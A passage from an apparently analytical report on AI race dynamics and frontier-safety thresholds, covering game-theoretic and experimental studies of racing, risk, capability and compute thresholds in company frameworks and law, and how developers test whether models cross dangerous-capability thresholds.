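Both supporters and critics of unilateral restraint can use this result. An 18-point fall in the chance of catastrophe would be a very large benefit, and the rivals slow down instead of speeding up. But by the model's formula for the prize, the careful laboratory's chance of winning falls from one in three to about one in eighty. A company that cares mainly about winning will not accept that voluntarily. The rivals' response is also uncertain. If the prize were less valuable, they would speed up after a small slowdown by one laboratory.

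In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two laboratories racing to 81% with four. This agrees with most of what Armstrong and colleagues found, though Gan assumes that each laboratory keeps its own computing power as others join. Rules that break up large AI companies might therefore reduce safety, which their supporters would need to weigh.

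Safety measures that do not limit speed achieve less than they seem to. In Gan's model, if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the laboratories would feel safer and race faster. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitments that leading companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it may make AI safer without slowing the race.

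One way to slow the laboratories without a speed limit is for all of them to publish their discoveries immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added to their shared frontier. In Gan's model, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals. Immediate publication also requires much more openness than letting a rival see how advanced a model is.

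### What volunteers did in a race

Models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people actually do by pairing volunteers online and asking each to run a company in a technology race.

In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. But a winner who had played unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

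The analysis covered 338 participants from 172 pairs. The players knew the maximum risk precisely, and they chose unsafe development 64% of the time when it was 10% and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

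The rules partly explain this. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safely, one unsafe choice is enough to win, and even in the riskiest group that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback. A sensible player would often take that risk. Once both players reason this way, each may need to make more unsafe choices to stay ahead.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. When a player's own last choice was safe, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%.

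The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. This effect was barely statistically significant in the full analysis that accounted for each player's first choice, and not significant in the one that left it out. In the estimates for players who had just chosen unsafe development, the pattern was reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to continue. The researchers did not predict these patterns in advance, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

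The experiment also left out the most relevant feature of AI, which is that a catastrophe would hurt the loser as well as the winner. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner. Two players who both chose unsafe development earned more per round than two who both chose safe development. The risk rose a little with each unsafe choice, so players never reached a level at which it made sense to stop. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that companies would cross a known threshold.

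Formal models of rival states also suggest that a lagging competitor does not always take the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that if the rivalry is moderate or the lagging state is not very capable, that state will not use a risky technology until it has caught up. In a bitter rivalry, it may use the technology while still behind.

A leader may also be able to keep a rival out of the race by sharing some of its discoveries. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose doing this on the condition that the lagging state gives up the most dangerous technology. Nuclear powers made a similar bargain when they offered help with civilian nuclear energy to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. The lagging state can resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so both have a reason to keep the agreement. But when being first is very valuable,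 the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

### When the location of the threshold is uncertain

Climate researchers have studied known thresholds much more directly, because a little more warming might push the climate past a tipping point. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15.

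In some groups the students knew they needed exactly 150 chips. In others they knew only a range, and the computer picked the number at random after they had contributed. Before contributing, everyone made a non-binding public pledge. The table gives the results for ten groups of each kind.

| Chips needed | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
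| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, and 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None, though one group lowered the risk by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, as Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is ten chips wide, each chip within it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. With a range of twenty chips, the reduction is 5 points, worth €0.75, so a selfish student will not buy the chip. The chip is worth less than it costs once the range is wider than about 16 chips.

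In an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was. This suggests that if AI companies agreed on which level was dangerous, they could commit to stopping there without settling whether passing it would kill thousands of people or billions.

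They are far from agreeing on that. But a group can tolerate more uncertainty when its members have more to lose. If each student had stood to lose €30 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been a range of about 32 chips. Companies that expected a catastrophe to destroy them might therefore stop even if they knew only roughly where the danger began. A company that considers a catastrophe very unlikely, or expects to survive one, would need a much more precise warning.

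AI also differs from the climate game in ways that make cooperation harder. The students' chips added up, so nine generous members could make up for one who gave nothing. In an AI race, the danger depends mostly on the most advanced model, so if nine companies stop below a dangerous level and the tenth goes past it, the nine cannot make up for this by being more careful. The students also had no rivals to beat, and one who gave nothing saved at most €11, whereas a company that breaks an agreement to stop might win much of the market. The 80% success rate with a known threshold is therefore probably too optimistic for AI companies, although there are fewer leading developers than there were students in each group.

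An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. Persuading companies that a dangerous level exists could make them somewhat more careful, even if it did not make them stop in time.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of the threshold is too weak to deter people, governments need to add penalties. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that don't join. A legal limit on AI could work similarly. Suppose experts think that models become dangerous somewhere between 80 and 120 on a capability scale. A company at 79 may gamble that the danger is still far away. But if the law revokes licenses at 80, the company knows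 it will lose its own by going further.

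## Can a dangerous level be stated precisely?

A law that revokes licenses when a model scores 80 needs a scale for that score, and nobody has one that measures danger directly. Computation, capability and estimated harm can serve as proxies, but the easier a proxy is to measure, the less information it provides about the danger.

### Turning a limit on harm into a limit on ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, on the grounds that risk thresholds are more principled and capability thresholds are easier to assess. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk to accept, such as the largest acceptable increase in the yearly chance of a biological attack. It would then build a risk model, which maps the ways an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and set the capability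 threshold at the level of ability where the risk would pass that limit. Testers could then mostly check what each new model can do, instead of estimating the risk from scratch every time.

Deriving thresholds from a limit on harm, such as expected deaths, lets a company compare different dangers in the same unit. A company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately may accept ten times as many expected deaths from one as from the other without noticing.

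Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies asked whether an ability could cause a catastrophe, but seldom how likely that was. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a similar method. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need for one of them. This can make a threshold too strict, because a disaster may remain very unlikely even when a model has the abilities it requires.

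A limit on harm, however, rewards low estimates. There have been so few serious AI incidents that an analyst can defend a wide range of numbers, and a company will prefer the ones that let it proceed. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. They also think risk estimates are too unreliable to settle a decision by themselves. A company that exceeded its risk threshold might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but not necessarily stop. That is reasonable while the estimates are poor, but it loses some of the benefit of setting the limit in advance, because the company can still argue that other considerations matter more.

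### Calculating expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried this kind of calculation for their proposed common thresholds. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm a successful attempt causes. The harm that AI adds is the result with AI minus the result without it. They then scale this added harm according to how the developer releases the model.

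Suppose criminals attempt some attack 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 2% adds another $100 million a year. If the model also makes attacks cheaper, and criminals make 15,000 attempts as a result, it adds $200 million a year in total.

Suppose the case with 10,000 attempts, where the added harm is $100 million, describes a model anyone can use through a public service. If the developer publishes the weights instead, users can remove the safeguards, and the added harm might double to $200 million. If only vetted customers can use the model, the added harm might fall by 99%, to $1 million. So a limit on harm can forbid one way of releasing a model and permit another, which a limit on ability alone cannot do.

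The same arithmetic can be used to set a capability threshold. A regulator willing to accept $50 million of added harm a year could allow the public release of any model that raises the success rate to no more than 1.5%, and testers could check models against that limit. But the threshold can be no more accurate than the regulator's guess about how many attempts criminals make. If they make 20,000 a year, the correct limit is 1.25%.

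### What the cyber estimate depends on

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide that cost among ten types of attack, then estimate how many more attempts a model like Mythos Preview would make possible and how many of those would succeed.

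| Who can use the model | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $136 billion |
| Anyone, through a public service | $68 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $39 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.3 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with $1 billion, which they take from the California and New York laws. Those laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The comparison is loose, because California's figure covers a single incident and the table adds up a year of mostly small ones. A developer would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that a public service creates to get below $1 billion.

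Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs by judgment. They set the numbers of attempts and success rates so that the ten types of attack would add up to $500 billion, and no measurements support their scaling for different kinds of release. They also count only new attempts, which leaves out anything existing criminals gain from AI. Their baseline includes 80 million phishing attempts a year, 10% of which succeed and cost $10,000 each. If AI raised that rate to 12%, those attempts would cost another $16 billion a year.

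Other choices push the estimate up. The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders, though Anterola and colleagues argue that the harm from a public release would exceed $1 billion anyway. Even if AI defenses canceled out all the added harm from simple attacks such as phishing, about $18 billion would remain, nearly all from attacks on large organizations. But that figure assumes that 60% of the new attacks on large organizations succeed, because Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in six of ten attempts. When Anterola and colleagues multiply estimated success rates for the separate steps of such an attack, they get 8.4%. That rate reduces the $18 billion to about $2.8 billion, or to about $0.6 billion if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year to begin with. The conclusion is still likely to be right, since these assumptions would all have to be wrong to overturn it, but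 it is less certain than the table makes it appear.

The estimate is also little help in deciding where to put the threshold. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $50 billion a year in harm, mostly through phishing and other simple fraud. A limit of $1 billion would therefore have ruled out the public release of much weaker models. Anterola and colleagues instead set a precise floor at the first complete attack, because no model before 2026 had managed one. They say the floor would stand even if the harm figures changed.

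Even this line needs more detail than "completes the attack." A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of crossing the line if testers give it ten attempts, and an 87% chance if they give it a hundred. Anterola and colleagues want to count the line as crossed only when the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, but under the statistical method they name, a single success always meets that condition. The number of attempts and the computing budget for each are therefore part of the threshold, and Anterola and colleagues rightly want to fix both in advance.

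### Three companies' wording for cyber risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two cyber thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it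 was preparing to release.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had a single cyber threshold, which a model crosses if it helps with high-impact attacks enough "for additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google's describes the harm that would result, so a model can cross either company's threshold without crossing the other's.

Suppose a model can break into the networks of medium-sized companies on its own, and criminals use it for 100 successful attacks a year that cost victims $1 million each. The model probably reaches OpenAI's High threshold because it automates whole attacks, but the $100 million of harm it adds does not reach Google's threshold if "severe" means billions.

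A model that only gives advice could do the opposite. Suppose it helps skilled groups attack critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and raises their success rate from 10% to 15%. Anterola and colleagues use baseline figures of 60 such attempts a year and $3 billion of harm per success. With those figures, the model would add three successful attacks and $9 billion of harm a year. That would probably reach Google's threshold, even though the model has automated nothing. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to OpenAI's wording because AI might make human attackers far more effective well before it can replace them.

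Anthropic's 2025 policy said that AI-enabled cyberattacks could pose serious risks but that the right threshold was not yet clear. The company dropped the category in February 2026, and version 3.4 of the policy does not restore it. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but that is true only of its voluntary policy. To comply with the California law that took effect in January 2026, Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks and sorts models into tiers. OpenAI also has risk tiers for cyberattacks in its Frontier Governance Framework, which is separate from its better-known policy. Anyone comparing the two companies now has to read two sets of thresholds for each.

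### Why biological weapons have no number

The three companies agree more closely on known biological weapons. Each sets a threshold at the point where a model gives substantial help to people with limited expertise or resources. Anterola and colleagues still could not express this threshold as a number.

In cybersecurity, analysts can check their estimates against thousands of recorded break-ins. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times for anyone to measure how often people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how many people they kill. Experts have to estimate all three numbers by imagining attacks that have never happened, and no later evidence can show which expert was right. Surveying more experts would show how much they disagree, but not how far off they all are.

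Tests of models do not fill this gap. Leading models score close to the maximum on questions about planning an attack, so those questions can no longer distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Anthropic has run trials that cover more of the process, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a threshold should look like once the evidence exists. It might apply when a model at least doubles an attacker's chance of success by helping with the practical steps that currently stop most people. They would judge this at the 90th percentile of many simulated outcomes, so a one in ten chance of such a doubling would be enough to cross the threshold. This allows for uncertainty in the estimates, but experts would still have to supply them.

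Vague wording has already caused trouble for Anthropic. Its threshold for novel weapons once covered any model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use them. Anterola and colleagues report that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it acknowledged that "many models already" fit the literal wording. The company said that this reading did not match the risks it was worried about and that it would probably revise the text.

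It did so in May. Under the new wording, a model reaches the threshold if it can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic specifies that the team using the model has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programs, and compares it with a team that has only the best AI of 2023. These details make the threshold much easier to apply. But Anthropic tightened the definition only after its models appeared to meet the old one, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether it corrected a mistake or moved the limit.

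### What counts as automated AI research

A model could cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in two ways. Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI could dramatically speed up AI progress, which Anthropic defines as doubling the rate.

Doubling the rate of progress is a much larger change than doubling what a company gains in a year. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain, so a company would need an 81-fold gain to make two years of progress in one. A 27-fold gain would equal only a year and a half of ordinary progress, because 27 is 9 × 3 and a threefold gain takes half a year. Making researchers twice as productive might not double the rate, since they may also be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

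A company can also reach 81-fold without much help from AI if it raises a great deal of money and increases its computation 27-fold instead of the usual threefold, while its algorithms improve threefold as usual. Anthropic therefore asks how fast progress would have been without significant help from AI. Since July 2026, its policy has required double that rate and also double the fastest rate it has ever sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. The table assumes that the fastest such rate was ninefold a year.

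| Actual yearly gain | Estimated gain without AI's help | Has the rate doubled by Anthropic's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| 81-fold | 9-fold | Yes |
| 81-fold | 27-fold | No, because AI made progress only a third faster |
| 9-fold | 3-fold | No, because progress is no faster than before |

In the last row, AI doubles the rate of progress the company would have had without it, but this only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that steady progress may simply stay steady. Critics could reply that a company in this position already depends heavily on AI for its research, which is itself dangerous if the AI is untrustworthy. Anthropic covers that danger with a separate threshold for misaligned systems that it relies on for important work.

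Nobody can observe the figures in the middle column, because a company cannot rerun the year without AI. It has to ask its staff how much time AI saved them or extrapolate from earlier years, and both methods leave a wide margin of error. METR's range for Anthropic's speedup, for example, ran from well below a doubling to well above it. The policy's further conditions, about what caused the doubling and what will follow it, also require judgment. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

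The other companies' definitions are also hard to compare. OpenAI's threshold requires a model to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. Google's requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If AI tripled the pace of progress for six months and the pace was normal for the other six, two years' worth of progress would happen in one year. That could meet Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's, and whether it met Google's would depend on what Google means by "substantially".

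Anterola and colleagues avoid the question of cause by measuring only how fast capabilities improve. They track a company's scores on an index that combines many capability tests, and compare the current rate of increase with the rate during a fixed earlier period. The period has to stay fixed because otherwise each acceleration would raise the baseline for judging the next. For Anthropic they use a baseline of about 16 points a year, so their fivefold threshold requires a gain of about 20 points in three months.

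Some argue that faster progress is dangerous whatever causes it, because defenders have less time to prepare for each new model. That is a good reason to leave the cause out of a rule about the speed of development. It is a weaker reason to leave it out of a rule about self-improvement, because a company that has sped up only by buying more chips must buy still more to keep accelerating.

Measuring speed from published models also creates a loophole. A company that gains 25 points in three months is progressing at 100 points a year, more than six times the baseline. If it waits another two months to release the model, its measured speed falls to 60 points a year, less than four times the baseline, and it stays under the limit. Anterola and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that auditors may have to examine unreleased models.

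### Counting computation

A compute threshold avoids most of these arguments, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before starting it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ and required developers of models above it to notify the government, report their test results and explain how they protected the model's weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

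At full speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and about four months to perform 10²⁶, based on the figures MIRI uses for the chip. Much of the appeal of a limit this size is that it leaves out almost every university and small company. It applies to the few developers whose models are most likely to be dangerous, without anyone having to judge the models first.

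The amount of computation used in training becomes a less reliable indicator of danger as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, regulators would have to lower a limit of 10²⁵ operations to about 10²³ after four years to cover the same capabilities. The lower limit would also cover many developers who are far from the frontier.

A count of training operations also leaves out the computation people use when they run a model. In AISI's simulated cyberattack, models did up to 59% better when testers let them process 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of 10 million. Anterola and colleagues report no sign that the improvement was leveling off. An attacker with a large budget can therefore get more out of a model than its training count suggests.

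Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, creates a further gap. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model, then 5 × 10²⁴ to train a small one on its answers. The small model falls below both limits but may have much of the large one's ability. A regulator could add the large model's operations to the small one's total. This would be harder if the answers came from a competitor's public service, because the small model's developer might not know how much computation the competitor had used.

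These weaknesses matter less if regulators use the limit only to choose which models to examine more closely. The developer of a harmless model above the limit would then have to do some extra testing, but society wouldn't lose the model as it would under a ban. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds as a first filter and base decisions about stopping on the other kinds of threshold. The filter can still miss a dangerous model that took little computation to train, so regulators would need another way to find such models.

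In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed one alternative, a framework for legislation that would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks and use revenue and spending thresholds to include very large developers. Spending is also easy to measure, and a spending threshold could cover a rich company that relies on distillation. But it would become less effective as training became cheaper, just as a compute threshold does. And no one can test a model's capabilities without knowing that the model exists.

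### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Other industries have put numbers on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

In the British nuclear industry, the annual risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries, companies whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A similar rule for AI would require developers to keep reducing risk even after it fell below the upper limit, which a single threshold would not.

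Numerical risk limits for nuclear plants do not transfer well to AI. A nuclear plant mostly endangers people who live nearby, while an AI disaster could reach everyone. If each of the world's eight billion people had a one in a million chance of dying from AI each year, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. That could mean that about 8,000 people die every year, or that there is a one in a million chance each year that everyone dies, which most people would consider far worse.

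Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. The Dutch nuclear industry accepts a one in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, but only a one in a billion chance of one that kills 1,000. Under this formula, the acceptable chance falls ten-thousandfold when the number of deaths rises a hundredfold. If a regulator applied it to an AI disaster that killed ten million people, the limit would be about one in a hundred million billion a year. No developer could show that its model was that safe, so the limit would amount to a ban. Regulators also cannot borrow a consensus from elsewhere, because the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies by a factor of up to 100,000 between industries and countries.

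Aviation and nuclear engineers can work with such small probabilities because they can list the ways a machine might fail, estimate the chance of each and combine them. Jackson and colleagues argue that this works much less well for AI because people use it for almost anything and its errors can be hard to recognize. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods for modeling these risks but does not define those methods. A limit of one in a billion would be precise, but a regulator could not tell whether a model met it.

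Choosing the limit also requires a judgment about how much benefit justifies a given risk. Maritime regulators estimated benefits from company revenue and used a standard from aviation to decide how much would justify the risk of one death. Koessler and colleagues point out that this would work badly for AI because revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery. The judgment also depends on which mistake people fear more. Someone who worries most about losing a useful medicine will accept a looser limit than someone who worries most about an epidemic, even if they agree on every probability.

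Companies make most of these judgments themselves. Under its 2026 framework, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable by considering how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and what other public models can already do. It aims to balance "safety with innovation" and admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Another company could weigh the same factors and reach the opposite decision without either company breaking a rule.

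Koessler and colleagues think regulators have a better claim than companies to set the limit, because most of the people at risk have no say in what a company does. But regulators cannot estimate the risk alone. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about who might attack and which targets are vulnerable. A government could set the acceptable level of harm and share what it knows about attackers, and companies could then show that their models stay below that level. The government would also have to check the companies' estimates, since companies benefit from low ones. The California and New York laws take a small step in this direction by specifying how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but they set no maximum probability, so companies still choose it themselves.

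## Can anyone tell in time that a threshold has been crossed?

Even a clearly worded threshold does little good if nobody notices that a model has crossed it until people rely on the model. Developers test for dangerous abilities with quick tests, which measure those abilities only indirectly, and with trials with human participants, which are more realistic but can take months. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly could not tell whether a model had reached a threshold, and they usually added safeguards anyway.

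### How developers test for dangerous abilities

Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which call for similar knowledge and skills without producing anything harmful. Some are multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, and others require the model to plan a long procedure using scientific software. Specialists also question the model for days to see where its advice would help an attacker and where it would fail.

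Most of these tests are what Anthropic calls rule-out tests. If a model fails a task that any dangerous model could do, the developer can conclude that it is below the threshold. Passing does not show that the model is dangerous, because answering questions about viruses is much easier than working with them. To show that a model is dangerous, developers need a rule-in test, which is harder to run. It usually includes an uplift study, a controlled trial that compares people who can use the model with people who cannot.

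According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), most company policies imply that such a study must recruit non-experts, show that the model would let them reliably produce and use a weapon, and find an improvement that is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Companies do not always say how large that is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one policy for promising to measure "material uplift" without defining it.

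A developer must set its warning level below the point of real danger, and the size of that gap depends largely on how fast models improve. Suppose models become dangerous at 100 on a capability scale and gain 5 points a month. If the developer starts a round of tests every three months and each round takes a month, its latest results can be four months old, and its newest model can be 20 points above the one it tested. If attackers could also get 10 points more out of a model than the testers did, the developer has to act at a measured score of 70. If progress doubles in speed, models gain 40 points in those four months, and the warning level has to fall to 50.

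### Anthropic's close call in May 2025

Claude Opus 4 is the best-documented case of a model near a threshold. In Anthropic's uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| What participants could use | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
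|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that a multiple of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's multiple was just below the lower limit. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, which could easily have happened with so few people, the multiple would have been 2.9.

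No model could have reached the upper limit, a multiple of 5, because a perfect score of 100% is only four times 25%. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. The trial could therefore have reassured Anthropic or left it in doubt, but it could not have clearly shown that the model was dangerous.

Other tests gave conflicting results. Opus 4 scored 83% on one virology exercise, above the 80% that Anthropic treated as a sign of danger, and 72% on another. But it beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have worried the company, and every participant in the uplift trial made critical errors. Anthropic also did not know how much a better plan on paper would help someone who had to carry it out in a laboratory.

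Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and released it under ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had decided after its previous model to use these safeguards for the next one, partly to practice before they became necessary. Classifiers blocked help with biological weapons, and Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the model's weights, which are very large. The company reserved the right to remove the protections if it found that the model was below the threshold.

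Some evidence suggests that the precaution was worthwhile. In an October 2026 reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended Anthropic's biological safeguards by citing concerning results in uplift trials, and added that the company had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. But the safeguards did not always work as intended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. A developer therefore has to detect failures in its safeguards as well as dangers in its models.

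### OpenAI's precautionary decisions

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, as having High capability in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but activated the safeguards for that level as a precaution. OpenAI gave the same explanation for GPT-5. In *Risky Business*, the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative praised the ChatGPT Agent decision as a model for other developers.

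Cyber capability followed a similar course, but OpenAI had more warning. It judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, was below the High threshold but expected models to cross it soon. TechInformed reports that the model scored 76% on hacking puzzles, compared with 27% for GPT-5 a few months earlier, and that OpenAI began planning as if each new model could reach that threshold.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at that level, again without definitive evidence. Irregular, an outside security company, reports in *Model Evaluation* that the model was strong on individual tasks but completed none of the company's longer attack scenarios. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI then trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and set up monitors that send suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

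Sam Altman announced that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026), which is more definite than OpenAI's technical account. The difference matters to anyone using safeguard decisions as a record of how dangerous models have become, because a company that adds safeguards whenever it is unsure may never find out when a model actually crossed the threshold.

The precautions also had fairly small downsides. OpenAI expected its monitors to affect a very small portion of traffic, and Anthropic expected its classifiers to need only moderate extra computation. But adding safeguards early settles what to do at only one threshold. Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic still had to rule out the need for ASL-4, and in 2025 it could do so confidently. By late 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest cybersecurity threshold.

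### Automated AI research

Tests of research ability stopped being useful sooner. In May 2025 Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of 42 programming problems, below Anthropic's limit of half. On a data-cleaning task designed by METR, it succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, well above the 20% limit, so Anthropic stopped using the task to rule out danger. All the researchers Anthropic surveyed said the model could not replace an entry-level colleague.

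Anthropic used another staff survey in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed the report in May, it objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged over about three months of use after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

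In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, basing this partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had also stopped being informative.

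That left the speed of progress as the main evidence, and it takes a long time to measure. According to Mowshowitz, METR found that Anthropic had been progressing twice as fast since October 2025, but published this only in November 2026. Some delay is unavoidable, because a single strong model may be a fluke. If it takes six months of results to distinguish a doubling from chance, the company will by then have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

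### Why a low score can mislead

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. On one set of virology questions, Anthropic set its threshold at 22.1%, the average score of human experts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded that threshold, yet Anthropic considered it safe enough to release without ASL-3 safeguards, so a higher score from the next model was little evidence of whether that model was dangerous.

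Developers can write harder tests, but these are expensive to make and check. METR (2026) noted in February that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had added much longer ones, and public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. When models perform this well, testers can no longer use ordinary human performance as a ceiling.

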